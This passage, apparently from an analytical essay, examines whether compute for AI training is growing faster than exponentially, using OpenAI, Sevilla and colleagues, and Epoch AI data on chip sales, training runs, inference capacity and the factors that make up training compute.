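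Faster chips explain part of this rise, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used one to eight graphics processors. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, and after that new methods let developers spread a training run across many more.

OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959. The compute these systems used had doubled about every two years until 2012, so the full record seemed to fall into "two distinct eras". Stanford University's AI Index repeated this reading in 2019. The passage, as reproduced by steve.blog (2019), gives a growth factor of about ten million since 2012. The 3.4-month trend reaches that figure in 2019 only if it is extended a year and a half beyond AlphaGo Zero.

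The extension was a mistake. By an estimate that Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, cite, the largest training run of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and proposed three trends:

| Trend | Systems fitted | Doubling time | 95% interval |
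|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| Regular-scale models, 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| Large-scale models, late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The large-scale models came from big companies with big budgets, and they started two to three orders of magnitude above the trend for regular models. This could explain why OpenAI found a doubling time of 3.4 months. A line fitted to regular models early on and large-scale models later is steeper than the long-run trend of either group. When Sevilla and colleagues pooled all the models in their own data from OpenAI's period, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, compared with 5.7 months over the full decade.

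"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" acknowledges choosing its large-scale models by eye and only afterwards setting the numerical threshold that separates them from the rest. If all the models are pooled into one trend instead, the doubling time lengthens after 2017 from about four months to about five. Doubling times do not keep getting shorter in either analysis. The data do strongly support the claim, long made by believers in acceleration, that training compute grew several times faster after 2010 than before.

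### Orban's case against two eras

David Orban sees the step around 2012 as only the visible part of a longer process. He wrote in *Jolting AI* in February 2020 that one can draw two straight segments through the OpenAI data, but that it is more useful to see an increasing acceleration. In *Shortening Doubling Rates Are The Engine of AGI Progress*, he calls Stanford's two eras a "naive conclusion" from coarse data, one that treats a continuing process as a static picture with a single shift.

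The objection has some force, because fitting two straight lines to a smooth upward bend produces two eras even if nothing changed where the lines meet. Nagy and colleagues ran into the same ambiguity with better data. But two distinct eras can also look like one smooth bend, so Orban needs evidence that doubling times kept shortening after 2012.

Orban's post on shortening doubling rates puts the growth of AI compute at close to ten times a year, a doubling time of about 3.6 months. OpenAI had already reported a doubling time of 3.4 months for the years up to 2017, so Orban's later figures don't show that the doubling time is getting shorter.

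In October 2020, Orban compared the four-month doubling time in Stanford's report with a two-month figure that Nvidia had just quoted, and predicted in *NVIDIA Proves that AI Is Jolting* that AI power would double about every month by around 2022. Growth at that pace would multiply compute 4,096-fold in a year, but in Sevilla and colleagues' data, which run to February 2022, the compute of large-scale models was doubling every nine or ten months. The forecast combined figures from two organisations that may not have measured the same thing, as did Orban's comparison of METR's doubling times five years later.

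### What two endpoints can prove

Orban's other main evidence also comes from Nvidia. Orban argues that the company's performance would have improved less than a thousandfold in ten years on "a merely exponential trend", but that it improved ten-millionfold.

A thousandfold gain in ten years is one particular exponential, with a doubling time of a year. A ten-millionfold gain is what another exponential gives, one that grows fivefold every year. Many other paths also lead from the same start to the same finish:

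| Growth per year, years 1 to 5 | Growth per year, years 6 to 10 | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 5× | 3,125× | 9.8 million× |
| 2.5× | 10× | 98× | 9.8 million× |
| 10× | 2.5× | 100,000× | 9.8 million× |

Growth was steady in the first case, sped up in the second and slowed sharply in the third. Two endpoints give only the average growth rate between them:

average *g* = ln(*N*_end / *N*_start) / *T*

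Determining whether the growth rate *g* rose requires at least a third reading between the first two, and in practice several more, because measurement errors can make growth in a short series appear to speed up or slow down. This is true even when the total increase is very large.

The total is also uncertain. According to The AI Corner's *NVIDIA's CEO handed Stanford students the playbook for the next 10 years*, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, put the company's ten-year gain at between 100,000 and 1,000,000 times, and said the difference doesn't matter at that scale. It matters somewhat for the growth rate, which would be between 3.2 and 4 times a year, compared with 5 times in Orban's version. Huang attributes the gain to designing chips, networks, storage and software together, so the figure covers much more than chip speed.

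### How a mixture speeds up

Even a properly measured rise in the growth rate can have an unexciting cause. Suppose a large component of computing power grows 1.4 times a year, and alongside it a component a thousandth its size grows 4 times a year. Neither ever changes its pace. Their total is

*N* = 1.4^*t* + 0.001 × 4^*t*

and its growth rate is the average of the two components' rates, weighted by their sizes. At first the small component hardly counts. As its share grows, it pulls the average up.

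| Year | Share of the fast component | Total's growth per year | Total's doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.40× | 24.6 months |
| 3 | 2.3% | 1.43× | 23.1 months |
| 5 | 16% | 1.66× | 16.5 months |
| 6.6 | 50% | 2.37× | 9.7 months |
| 8 | 82% | 3.30× | 7.0 months |
| 10 | 97% | 3.89× | 6.1 months |
| 12 | 99.7% | 3.99× | 6.0 months |

The doubling time falls from 23 months to 7 between years three and eight, then settles at six months. Growth is super-exponential during those five years, and an observer with only that data might well expect the doubling time to shrink to weeks.

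If *a* and *b* are the growth rates of the slow and fast components and *s* is the fast one's share of the total, then

*g* = *a* + (*b* − *a*)*s*

*g*′ = (*b* − *a*)²*s*(1 − *s*)

The acceleration *g*′ is greatest at about 6.6 years, when the two components are equal and *s* is one half, and it declines after that. Someone who extended the trend in a straight line from that point would predict growth of more than 10 times a year by year 12, when the true figure is just under 4.

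Any sum of exponentials with different rates accelerates like this, even without feedback, but its growth rate can never exceed that of its fastest-growing member. Record performance across technologies behaves similarly. If each technology improves along its own straight line on a logarithmic chart, the record moves from one line to a steeper one, so its path can only bend upward. The series that Nagy and colleagues used pass through several technologies, from punch cards to optical disks and from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so some of their acceleration may have arisen this way. For the acceleration to continue, people must keep inventing technologies that improve faster than all the earlier ones. Kurzweil's theory of successive technologies in effect assumes that they will.

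AI has produced a related pattern. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the training compute of notable language models had grown by a factor of 9.5 a year since mid-2017, about twice as fast as that of notable AI models in general. Language models had started small, but around mid-2020 they caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind, and growth among the ten largest language models slowed to a factor of about 5 a year. Unlike the fast component in the example above, a component that draws on a limited total has to slow down eventually.

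### Telling one shift from continuing acceleration

In both readings of the AI record, compute grew faster after 2010 than before, but the readings differ on how growth changed within each era. With a single shift, the doubling time stays near 21 months until 2010 and near 6 months afterwards. With a double exponential that has the same average growth rate in each era as the single shift, the doubling time shrinks from more than eight years in 1952 to about seven and a half months in 2010, and to under four and a half months by 2022.

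The two curves start together in 1952 and meet again in 2010, but in 1981 they differ by a factor of more than 600. A gap that large would show up even in OpenAI's older figures, which it estimated only to within an order of magnitude. OpenAI and Sevilla and colleagues both describe the systems of that first era as roughly following Moore's law, which favours a single shift, but 19 systems in 58 years are too few to settle the matter.

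Epoch AI fitted four curves to the data since 2010: a simple exponential, an exponential with one change of rate, an exponential with one sudden jump, and a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. For models that were among the ten largest when they came out, excluding two outlying versions of AlphaGo, the hyperbolic curve fit worst, with a BIC score of 262 (lower is better). The simple exponential scored 222, the exponential with a jump 203, and the exponential with a change of rate 202. In the best-fitting curve, growth slowed to about 4.2 times a year after 2018. One plausible reason, which Epoch AI offers without much confidence, is that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so developers could expand quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

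The test was much less decisive for notable models of all sizes, where the simple exponential scored 1,352 and the hyperbolic curve 1,355. Epoch AI could not rule out an acceleration in this group, and noted that the contrast between the decades before and after 2010 is consistent with a smooth acceleration.

Curves that fit past data equally well soon diverge, so forecasts distinguish them better than fits do. The double exponential described above implies that compute grew about sevenfold a year between early 2022 and mid-2024. Epoch AI's estimate for notable models in that period was a factor of 4.4 a year, but its 90% interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8, which is wide enough to include either curve. A few more years of data would narrow the interval. If the growth rate only stepped up around 2010, later estimates should stay near a factor of 4 or 5 a year, but if it is still rising, they should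 pass 10 by the end of 2026.

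## Is the compute used for AI growing faster than exponentially now?

By the latest estimates, training compute is growing at less than half the tenfold yearly rate that continued acceleration would imply by now. Chip sales, which are easier to count, have grown more slowly since 2024 than they did in 2023. A few measures do seem to be speeding up, but each can be explained without a rising growth rate.

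### Chips sold each quarter

Compute additions have the most regular record because chip companies report their revenue every three months. Epoch AI infers the number of chips sold from revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports, then converts the chips to H100-equivalents. In October 2026, it estimated that additions had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. That is slower than in 2023, when additions grew roughly sixfold, with a doubling time of less than five months, as developers bought Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

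Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown might reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no Rubin sales in the fiscal quarter that ended in July.

The previous change of generation shows how much such lulls can matter. The table adds up Epoch AI's estimates for all manufacturers, as they stood in January 2026. The last column converts each quarter's growth into a yearly factor.

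| Quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Growth on the previous quarter, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, first | 0.92 million | |
| 2024, second | 1.12 million | 2.1× |
| 2024, third | 1.36 million | 2.2× |
| 2024, fourth | 1.90 million | 3.8× |
| 2025, first | 2.72 million | 4.2× |
| 2025, second | 3.05 million | 1.6× |
| 2025, third | 3.89 million | 2.7× |

AI compute grew by an average factor of 2.6 a year over the whole period, but the doubling time varied. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, arrived in the last quarter of 2024. By early 2025 the doubling time had fallen from eleven months to under six, but one quarter later it was eighteen months. Someone who looked only at the data through early 2025 could have concluded that AI was jolting.

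A similar jump happened in 2026. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of compute in its third fiscal quarter, twice as much as in its second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the number of chips rose by only about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips. Nobody expects Broadcom's shipments to keep doubling every quarter, which would multiply them by 16 in a year.

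### Why the stock has to slow down

The growth rate of 3.3 times a year for the compute stock has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI fitted the trend to the chips sold each quarter, not to the running total, so the figure is strictly an average growth rate for additions over a period that includes the surge of 2023. The total and the additions would grow at the same rate under steady exponential growth, but their rates differ after a surge.

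The same data also show how fast the stock itself grew, though only Nvidia and Google have figures from before 2024. The total of their chips sold since the start of 2022 grew 5.4-fold in the year to September 2023, 4.0-fold in the next year and 3.3-fold in the year after that. The count starts from zero in January 2022, which exaggerates the early growth and therefore the slowdown. If the world already had older chips equivalent to 200,000 H100s, the three factors would be 3.2, 3.5 and 3.2. The growth rate doesn't rise steadily in either case.

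There is also a mathematical reason to expect the stock to slow. Let *S* be the stock and *A* the rate at which buyers add to it. If nobody retires any chips, then *S*′ = *A*, and the stock's relative growth rate is

*g*_S = *A* / *S*

Differentiating gives

*g*_S′ = *A*′/*S* − *AS*′/*S*² = *g*_S(*g*_A − *g*_S)

where *g*_A is the growth rate of additions. If the stock is growing faster than additions, the bracket is negative, so the stock's growth rate falls. If it is growing more slowly than additions, its growth rate rises. When *g*_A is constant, *g*_S therefore approaches it from either side. Retirement doesn't change this. If owners scrap a constant fraction *d* of the stock each year, the factor in front of the bracket becomes *g*_S + *d*, but the bracket stays the same.

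Suppose the stock starts at 10 units and buyers add 23 in the first year, so it grows 3.3-fold. Additions then grow 2.5-fold each year.

| Year | Units added | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 33 | 3.30× |
| 2 | 57.5 | 90.5 | 2.74× |
| 3 | 144 | 234 | 2.59× |
| 4 | 359 | 594 | 2.53× |

Most of the slowdown comes in the first year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the real stock tripled in 2025 and that additions that year were 2.7 times those of 2024. These figures suggest that the stock is already on this path. If it tripled in 2025, buyers added twice the amount that existed at the start of the year. Additions in 2024 were then 2/2.7, or 74%, of the stock at the end of 2024, so the stock must have grown nearly fourfold that year.

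The equation also shows how the stock's growth can misleadingly appear to be accelerating. If additions switch from one constant growth rate to a higher one, the stock's growth rate keeps rising for a year or two, even though the growth rate of additions has stopped rising. The stock can keep growing super-exponentially only if additions do too.

In a short data series, the effect of shrinking chip installation delays could easily be mistaken for accelerating compute growth. Operating compute grows faster while the delay is shrinking, though a constant delay doesn't change the growth rate of an exponential curve. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. If the average delay across the industry fell from two quarters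 to one, operating compute would therefore get a one-off boost of about a third. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was down to weeks.

The largest single sites seem to provide better evidence of a speed-up, but that evidence rests on two doubling times that aren't comparable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months since 2019, with the number of chips and the speed of each chip both growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Epoch AI now reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The first study measured supercomputers in 16-bit arithmetic and captured only 10–20% of existing capacity, while the second series counts whole data centres in H100-equivalents and covers about two years.

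### The largest training runs

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used for training, so most figures are estimates. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch AI's database, explains how Epoch AI makes them. Where Epoch AI knows enough about a model's design and training data, it counts the operations. Otherwise it multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and an assumed fraction of peak speed that the developer achieved. If those details are also missing, it may compare the model's benchmark scores with those of other models. Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative". The 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 either way for a confident estimate, 10 for a likely one and 31 for a speculative one.

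The largest known run is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI said the run was its largest ever and used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). If 100,000 chips each did one petaFLOP of useful work per second, they would need 109 days to reach the estimated total. The number of chips alone can't confirm that estimate, because halving either their running time or their speed would halve the total.

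In 2024, Epoch AI checked its trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, at growth rates of four and five times a year. The estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra fell between the two projections. The table adds xAI's Grok 4 and Astra to the same calculation, with amounts in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Model | Release | At 4× a year from GPT-3 | At 5× a year from GPT-3 | Estimate |
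|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 36 | 110 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 180 | 720 | 94 |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is also within the range. Astra is below it, with about half the compute that fourfold annual growth would give and an eighth of what fivefold growth would give. If we start from Grok 4 instead, fivefold annual growth would have led to a run of about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The record rose only 1.9-fold in those fourteen months, or 1.7-fold a year.

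Two models are too few to establish a slowdown. Even if both estimates deserved the "confident" label and their errors were independent, the true change from Grok 4 to Astra could be anywhere from a 60% fall to a ninefold rise. That range includes the 6.4-fold rise needed to match the trend of fivefold growth a year. The longer comparison is a little more informative. If the Astra estimate is right to within a factor of 3, the record has grown less than fivefold a year since GPT-3, but if the estimate is right only to within a factor of 10, the record may have kept up with the trend.

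The list of models is also incomplete. Our World in Data noted in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. The seven models at the top of the list all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November. A larger run than Astra's may well exist. Missing runs can only raise the true record above the known one, which weakens the evidence for a slowdown.

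Trends fitted to many models depend less on individual estimates, but they do depend on which models count. Epoch AI calculated the following growth rates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

| Models | 2010 to June 2020 | 2010 to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 3.2× a year (2.7 to 3.8) | 4.1× a year (3.7 to 4.6) |
| Among the ten largest when released | 6.9× a year (5.9 to 8.0) | 5.3× a year (4.9 to 5.7) |

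Adding four more years of data raised the estimated growth rate for notable models and lowered it for the largest ones. The first row is the best evidence in the training compute data that doubling times have shortened, from about seven months to six. Our World in Data's more recent figure, about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, is slightly higher but within the earlier interval. The most likely explanation for the faster growth is that language models were catching up with the largest systems. This raises the average growth rate only until the gap closes, and compute growth at the frontier was slowing meanwhile.

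After 2018, compute at the frontier grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, or 3.3 with them. DeepMind used most of the compute for these two systems to simulate games that generated training data, so training a model and running one were already hard to separate then.

Most of the compute at a large laboratory now goes to things other than the biggest training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from about 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. If each did a third of a petaFLOP of useful work per second, the 1.7 million could do about 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, 19 times the estimate for Astra. OpenAI also needs compute for experiments, other models and answering users' requests.

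Choices about how to use compute can therefore break the trend in training runs while total compute keeps growing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes one such break in 2025. Each main GPT release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training, but OpenAI abandoned the pattern after the larger GPT-4.5 disappointed. A year later, the central estimate for Astra's whole training run was still slightly below that amount.

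### Running models

As more compute goes into running models, which AI developers call inference, the speed of arithmetic becomes a less useful measure of it. A language model produces its answer in small pieces called tokens. For each step, the chips must fetch the model's parameters from memory as well as do the arithmetic. If the two jobs overlap perfectly, the time per step is at least

max(operations / arithmetic speed, bytes fetched / memory bandwidth)

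A chip with twice the arithmetic speed but the same memory bandwidth produces tokens no faster if memory bandwidth is the bottleneck. A model spread over several chips also has to wait for data to travel between them.

A FLOP count misses differences in memory between chips. For example, Nvidia's H100 and H200 have different memory specifications, but Epoch AI's chip sales data count each H200 as one H100-equivalent. Nvidia also reports sales of the two together, so to estimate total memory bandwidth, Epoch AI had to model the switch from the H100 to the H200 with an S-curve anchored to six public data points.

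*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second. Its unit is the performance of a newer Nvidia chip, the GB300. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, applied the index to chip sales data. It found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of about five and a half months, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold, a doubling time of nearly nine months.

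Inference capacity thus appears to grow much faster than raw compute on the same chips, because the newer ones improved more at inference than at arithmetic. The faster rate is more relevant to how many agents the world can run. But a single yearly growth factor isn't evidence of acceleration. If every new generation of chips brings the same extra gain, inference capacity will still grow exponentially, at a faster rate than raw compute. Its growth would be super-exponential only if the extra gain kept getting bigger.

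Even a good inference measure depends on how people use the hardware. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 48,900 tokens per second, or 32 per user. With five requests, it produced 804 per second, or 161 per user. The heavier load produced 61 times as many tokens per second, but one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token, compared with about a fifth of a second under the lighter load. A shift from quick replies to large batches of background work could raise measured output a great deal without any new chips.

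### How long a record would settle the question?

At the frontier, no consistently defined series shows doubling times that keep getting shorter. Growth in additions to the compute stock has slowed since 2023, so growth in the stock itself must eventually slow too. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs has slowed since about 2018. Growth has sped up across all notable models, but models behind the frontier catching up can explain this. If a series is too short or too noisy to reveal acceleration, failing to see any is only weak evidence that there is none.

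Suppose one fits a gently curved line to the logarithm of compute:

ln *N* = *a* + *gt* + ½*g*′*t*²

Growth is super-exponential if *g*′ is positive. With *n* evenly spaced readings over *T* years, each with an independent error of standard deviation *σ* on the logarithmic scale, the standard error of *g*′ is roughly

27*σ* / (√*n* · *T*²)

Doubling the number of readings in the same period reduces the error by about 30%, while doubling the length of the record, with the same number of readings per year, reduces it by more than 80%.

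The quarterly additions in the table above scatter by about 7% around a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Assuming 10% scatter, to allow for errors in the estimates themselves, ten quarters of data are too few to detect even a large change. If yearly growth had risen from a factor of 1.8 to 3.5 over that time, or fallen by as much, the estimate of *g*′ would be only two standard errors from zero. The possible slowdown since 2024 therefore remains uncertain, and a moderate acceleration would be just as hard to detect.

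The next table shows how long a record has to be before a rise in the growth rate reaches two standard errors. The "fast" rise multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.6 over three years, for example from 2.5 to 4. The "slow" rise is the one in Kurzweil's formula, where the growth rate increases by about 13% in a decade.

| Series | Typical error | Rise | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly compute additions | 10% | fast | about 3 years |
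| Quarterly compute additions | 10% | slow | about 9 years |
| Ten training runs a year, "confident" estimates | factor of 3 | fast | about 5½ years |
| Ten training runs a year, "likely" estimates | factor of 10 | fast | about 7½ years |

These lengths are optimistic. If a real rise is two standard errors in size, a test would detect it only about half the time, and detecting it four times out of five takes a record about 15% longer. The formula also assumes independent errors, but quarters within one chip generation tend to fall on the same side of the trend. To distinguish a bend in the trend from a product cycle, a record of chip sales should include at least two full generations, and the record that starts in 2024 begins in the middle of the H100 generation. The record of training runs since GPT-3 is already more than six years long, which would be about enough to detect a fast rise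 if so many of the newest models weren't missing.

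## What would have to keep rising for compute growth to accelerate?

Training compute is the product of a few simpler quantities, such as the number of chips and the length of the run. Each has its own record and limits, so we can examine which of them could make compute growth accelerate, even though the record of total compute is too short to show whether growth is already accelerating.

### Adding up the growth rates

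The compute *C* of a training run is

*C* = *n* × *s* × *u* × *D*

where *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the peak speed of each chip, *u* is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieves) and *D* is the run's duration. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 2.5 petaFLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, do about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The number of chips depends on money. If a developer spends *B* on chips at a price *p* each and gives a fraction *f* of them to one run, then *n* = *fB*/*p*, and

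*C* = *f* × *B* × (*s*/*p*) × *u* × *D*

Here *s*/*p* is performance per dollar. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the relative growth rates add:

*g*_C = *g*_f + *g*_B + *g*_(s/p) + *g*_u + *g*_D

If every growth rate on the right is constant, the total's growth rate is constant too, however fast the factors grow. By contrast, the mixture of fast and slow components described earlier speeds up even though neither component does. A product accelerates only if the growth rate of some factor rises by more than the other rates fall. A factor that has stood still can also start to grow, for instance if developers begin to spread single runs over more and more data centres. That raises the total's growth rate once, but the new factor would have to speed up to raise it again.

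Epoch AI has measured three of the factors in the largest training runs since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | *g* per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 0.52 | 40% |
| Duration | 1.53× | 0.43 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 0.34 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6 times a year, but training compute grew 4.2 times a year. The two differ because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3 times a year.

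*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reaches a similar total from the hardware side. The performance of the largest company-owned systems, measured at the fastest number format each chip supports, grew 3.0 times a year, and training runs lengthened 1.4 times a year, for a combined 4.2 times a year. The hardware cost of leading systems of all kinds grew 1.9 times a year while their 16-bit performance grew 2.5 times, so most of the performance growth came from bigger budgets, and performance per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year.

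The newest figures also point to money. Epoch AI's growth rates for training cost and chip performance per dollar, 3.5 and 1.49 times a year, multiply to 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, cost accounts for about three-quarters of that. (Cost includes duration here, because a longer run ties up the chips for longer.)

Performance per dollar is the only factor whose growth rate has visibly risen recently. Epoch AI estimates that it improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over the longer term, this looks like a product cycle. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016, which works out to 49% a year over nine years, the same as the average since 2023.

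### Utilisation and the share given to one run

Some factors have a ceiling. A factor that can rise at most tenfold can supply at most 3.3 doublings, whether over one year or ten. Such a factor can speed up compute growth for a while, but its own growth must eventually fall to zero, and compute growth then slows.

Utilisation is the clearest example of an input that cannot keep rising, since it cannot exceed 100%. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, it grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year. Starting from 40%, it would reach 100% in less than ten years at that pace, and real runs will stop well short of that. According to The Information, a technology news site, a researcher at a rival of xAI said that most of xAI's competitors find it difficult to exceed 40%. xAI, with around 500,000 Nvidia chips, was at about 11%. A company at 11% could more than triple its useful compute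 by reaching 40%, without buying more chips, but it could not repeat that gain.

Average utilisation may also fall, even as engineers improve each stage of training, if reinforcement learning takes up more of each run. In this later stage, a model generates many attempts at each task, and generating text uses less of a chip's arithmetic capacity than ordinary training does.

The share of compute given to one run has more room to grow. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. These figures cover all the models a company released in about a year, so the largest single run had a smaller share. They are also shares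 of spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of FLOP was probably higher.

A developer could move much of its remaining compute into one enormous training run, but it uses that compute for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and tests of which ideas work. Without these, it would know much less about what to train.

Leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Their compute can grow faster than the world's total for some years, but only until their share reaches 100% at the latest.

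### Why training runs cannot keep getting longer

Longer training runs get more compute from the same chips. Epoch AI found that the length of the largest language-model runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out. But hardware and algorithms improve during a run, so if one developer trains for three years, a rival who starts later can finish on the same date with a better model.

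Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a formula. Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier leaves more time for training, but it commits the developer to older chips and older methods. Let *g* be the rate at which hardware and algorithms together improve what a dollar can do. A run of length *L* that ends on the chosen date then has an effective compute proportional to

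*L* × e^(−*gL*)

The first factor is the time available and the second is the penalty for starting early. Differentiating gives

e^(−*gL*) × (1 − *gL*) = 0

so the best length is *L* = 1/*g*. Beyond that point, starting a day earlier loses more in quality than it gains in time.

In its 2025 update, Epoch AI assumed that hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35 times a year and that algorithms improve 3 times a year. Then *g* is 0.30 + 1.10 = 1.40 per year, and 1/*g* is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. With those central rates, the formula gives the following results for runs of other lengths:

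| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

The peak is broad. Extending a run from 6 months to 8.6 months raises its FLOP count by 43% on the same chips, but the run must start that much earlier, so the developer is only 6% better off on the chosen date. Even small drawbacks to a longer run could therefore persuade developers to stop sooner, and delay is a significant one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

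The limit depends heavily on which improvements the developer is waiting for. With hardware improvements alone, at the slower rate estimated in 2022, it was 3.6 years. Adding algorithmic progress lowered it to 1.2 years, and adding rising budgets as well lowered it to 6.5 months. Rising budgets matter less if developers can add new chips during a run, because they can start before they have all the money. In a calculation added in May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues put the limit for that case at 10.2 months.

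Algorithms now account for 1.10 of the 1.40 in Epoch AI's central estimate. The calculation assumes that a developer more or less fixes the training method at the start, which seems to me the weakest assumption in the model. If developers could adopt each new method partway through without losing much of what the model had already learned, the limit would move towards the 3.3 years implied by hardware progress alone, at 1.35 times a year.

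Other objections favour shorter runs. A company that rents a small part of a large cloud does best to wait, then rent many chips for a short time just before the deadline. A company that buys chips can use them for other work after the run, so it also has less reason to buy early. Few developers have a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues reply that competition has much the same effect, because among many laboratories that start at different times, those with runs near the best length will release the largest models.

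If training runs keep lengthening on trend and the limit on their length holds, they will reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could prevent this slowdown by adding chips faster. But longer runs are most of the reason training compute grows faster than the world's chip stock. Once runs stop lengthening, compute for the largest ones can grow faster than the stock for long only if they use a rising share of it.

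Faster progress also lowers the limit on how long a training run should last. Replacing the 1.35 for performance per dollar with the latest estimate, 1.49, shortens the best run from 8.6 months to 8.0. With the 1.35 unchanged, a sixfold yearly improvement in algorithms, the top of Epoch AI's range, would shorten it to 5.7 months. Shorter runs would then reduce training compute just as the rest of the field sped up.

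It is hard to check whether training runs have kept getting longer. The trend implies that a model released in September 2026 would have trained for about seven months. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 109 days, only about half that, but it depends on an assumed chip speed and an uncertain total.

Published documentation gives little information about how long development takes. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 openly released models or groups of models and found that only two met its standard for disclosing development time. Some of the others gave chip-hours or budgets, but without enough detail. Disclosure is not clearly improving either, since scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in only six. In November 2026, Epoch AI's dashboard still listed longer training as a source of growth, but Epoch's detailed measurement of the trend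 dates from 2025.

### How far the bounded factors could go

The bounded factors would add the most if OpenAI raised all of them to their ceilings. The starting points for estimating that maximum are rough and come from different years, and the 109 days calculated for Astra stand in for the current length of a run.

| Factor | From | To | Gain | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 40% | 100% | 2.5× | 1.3 |
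| Duration | 3.6 months | 8.6 months | 2.4× | 1.3 |
| Final runs' share of research and development compute | 10% | 100% | 10× | 3.3 |
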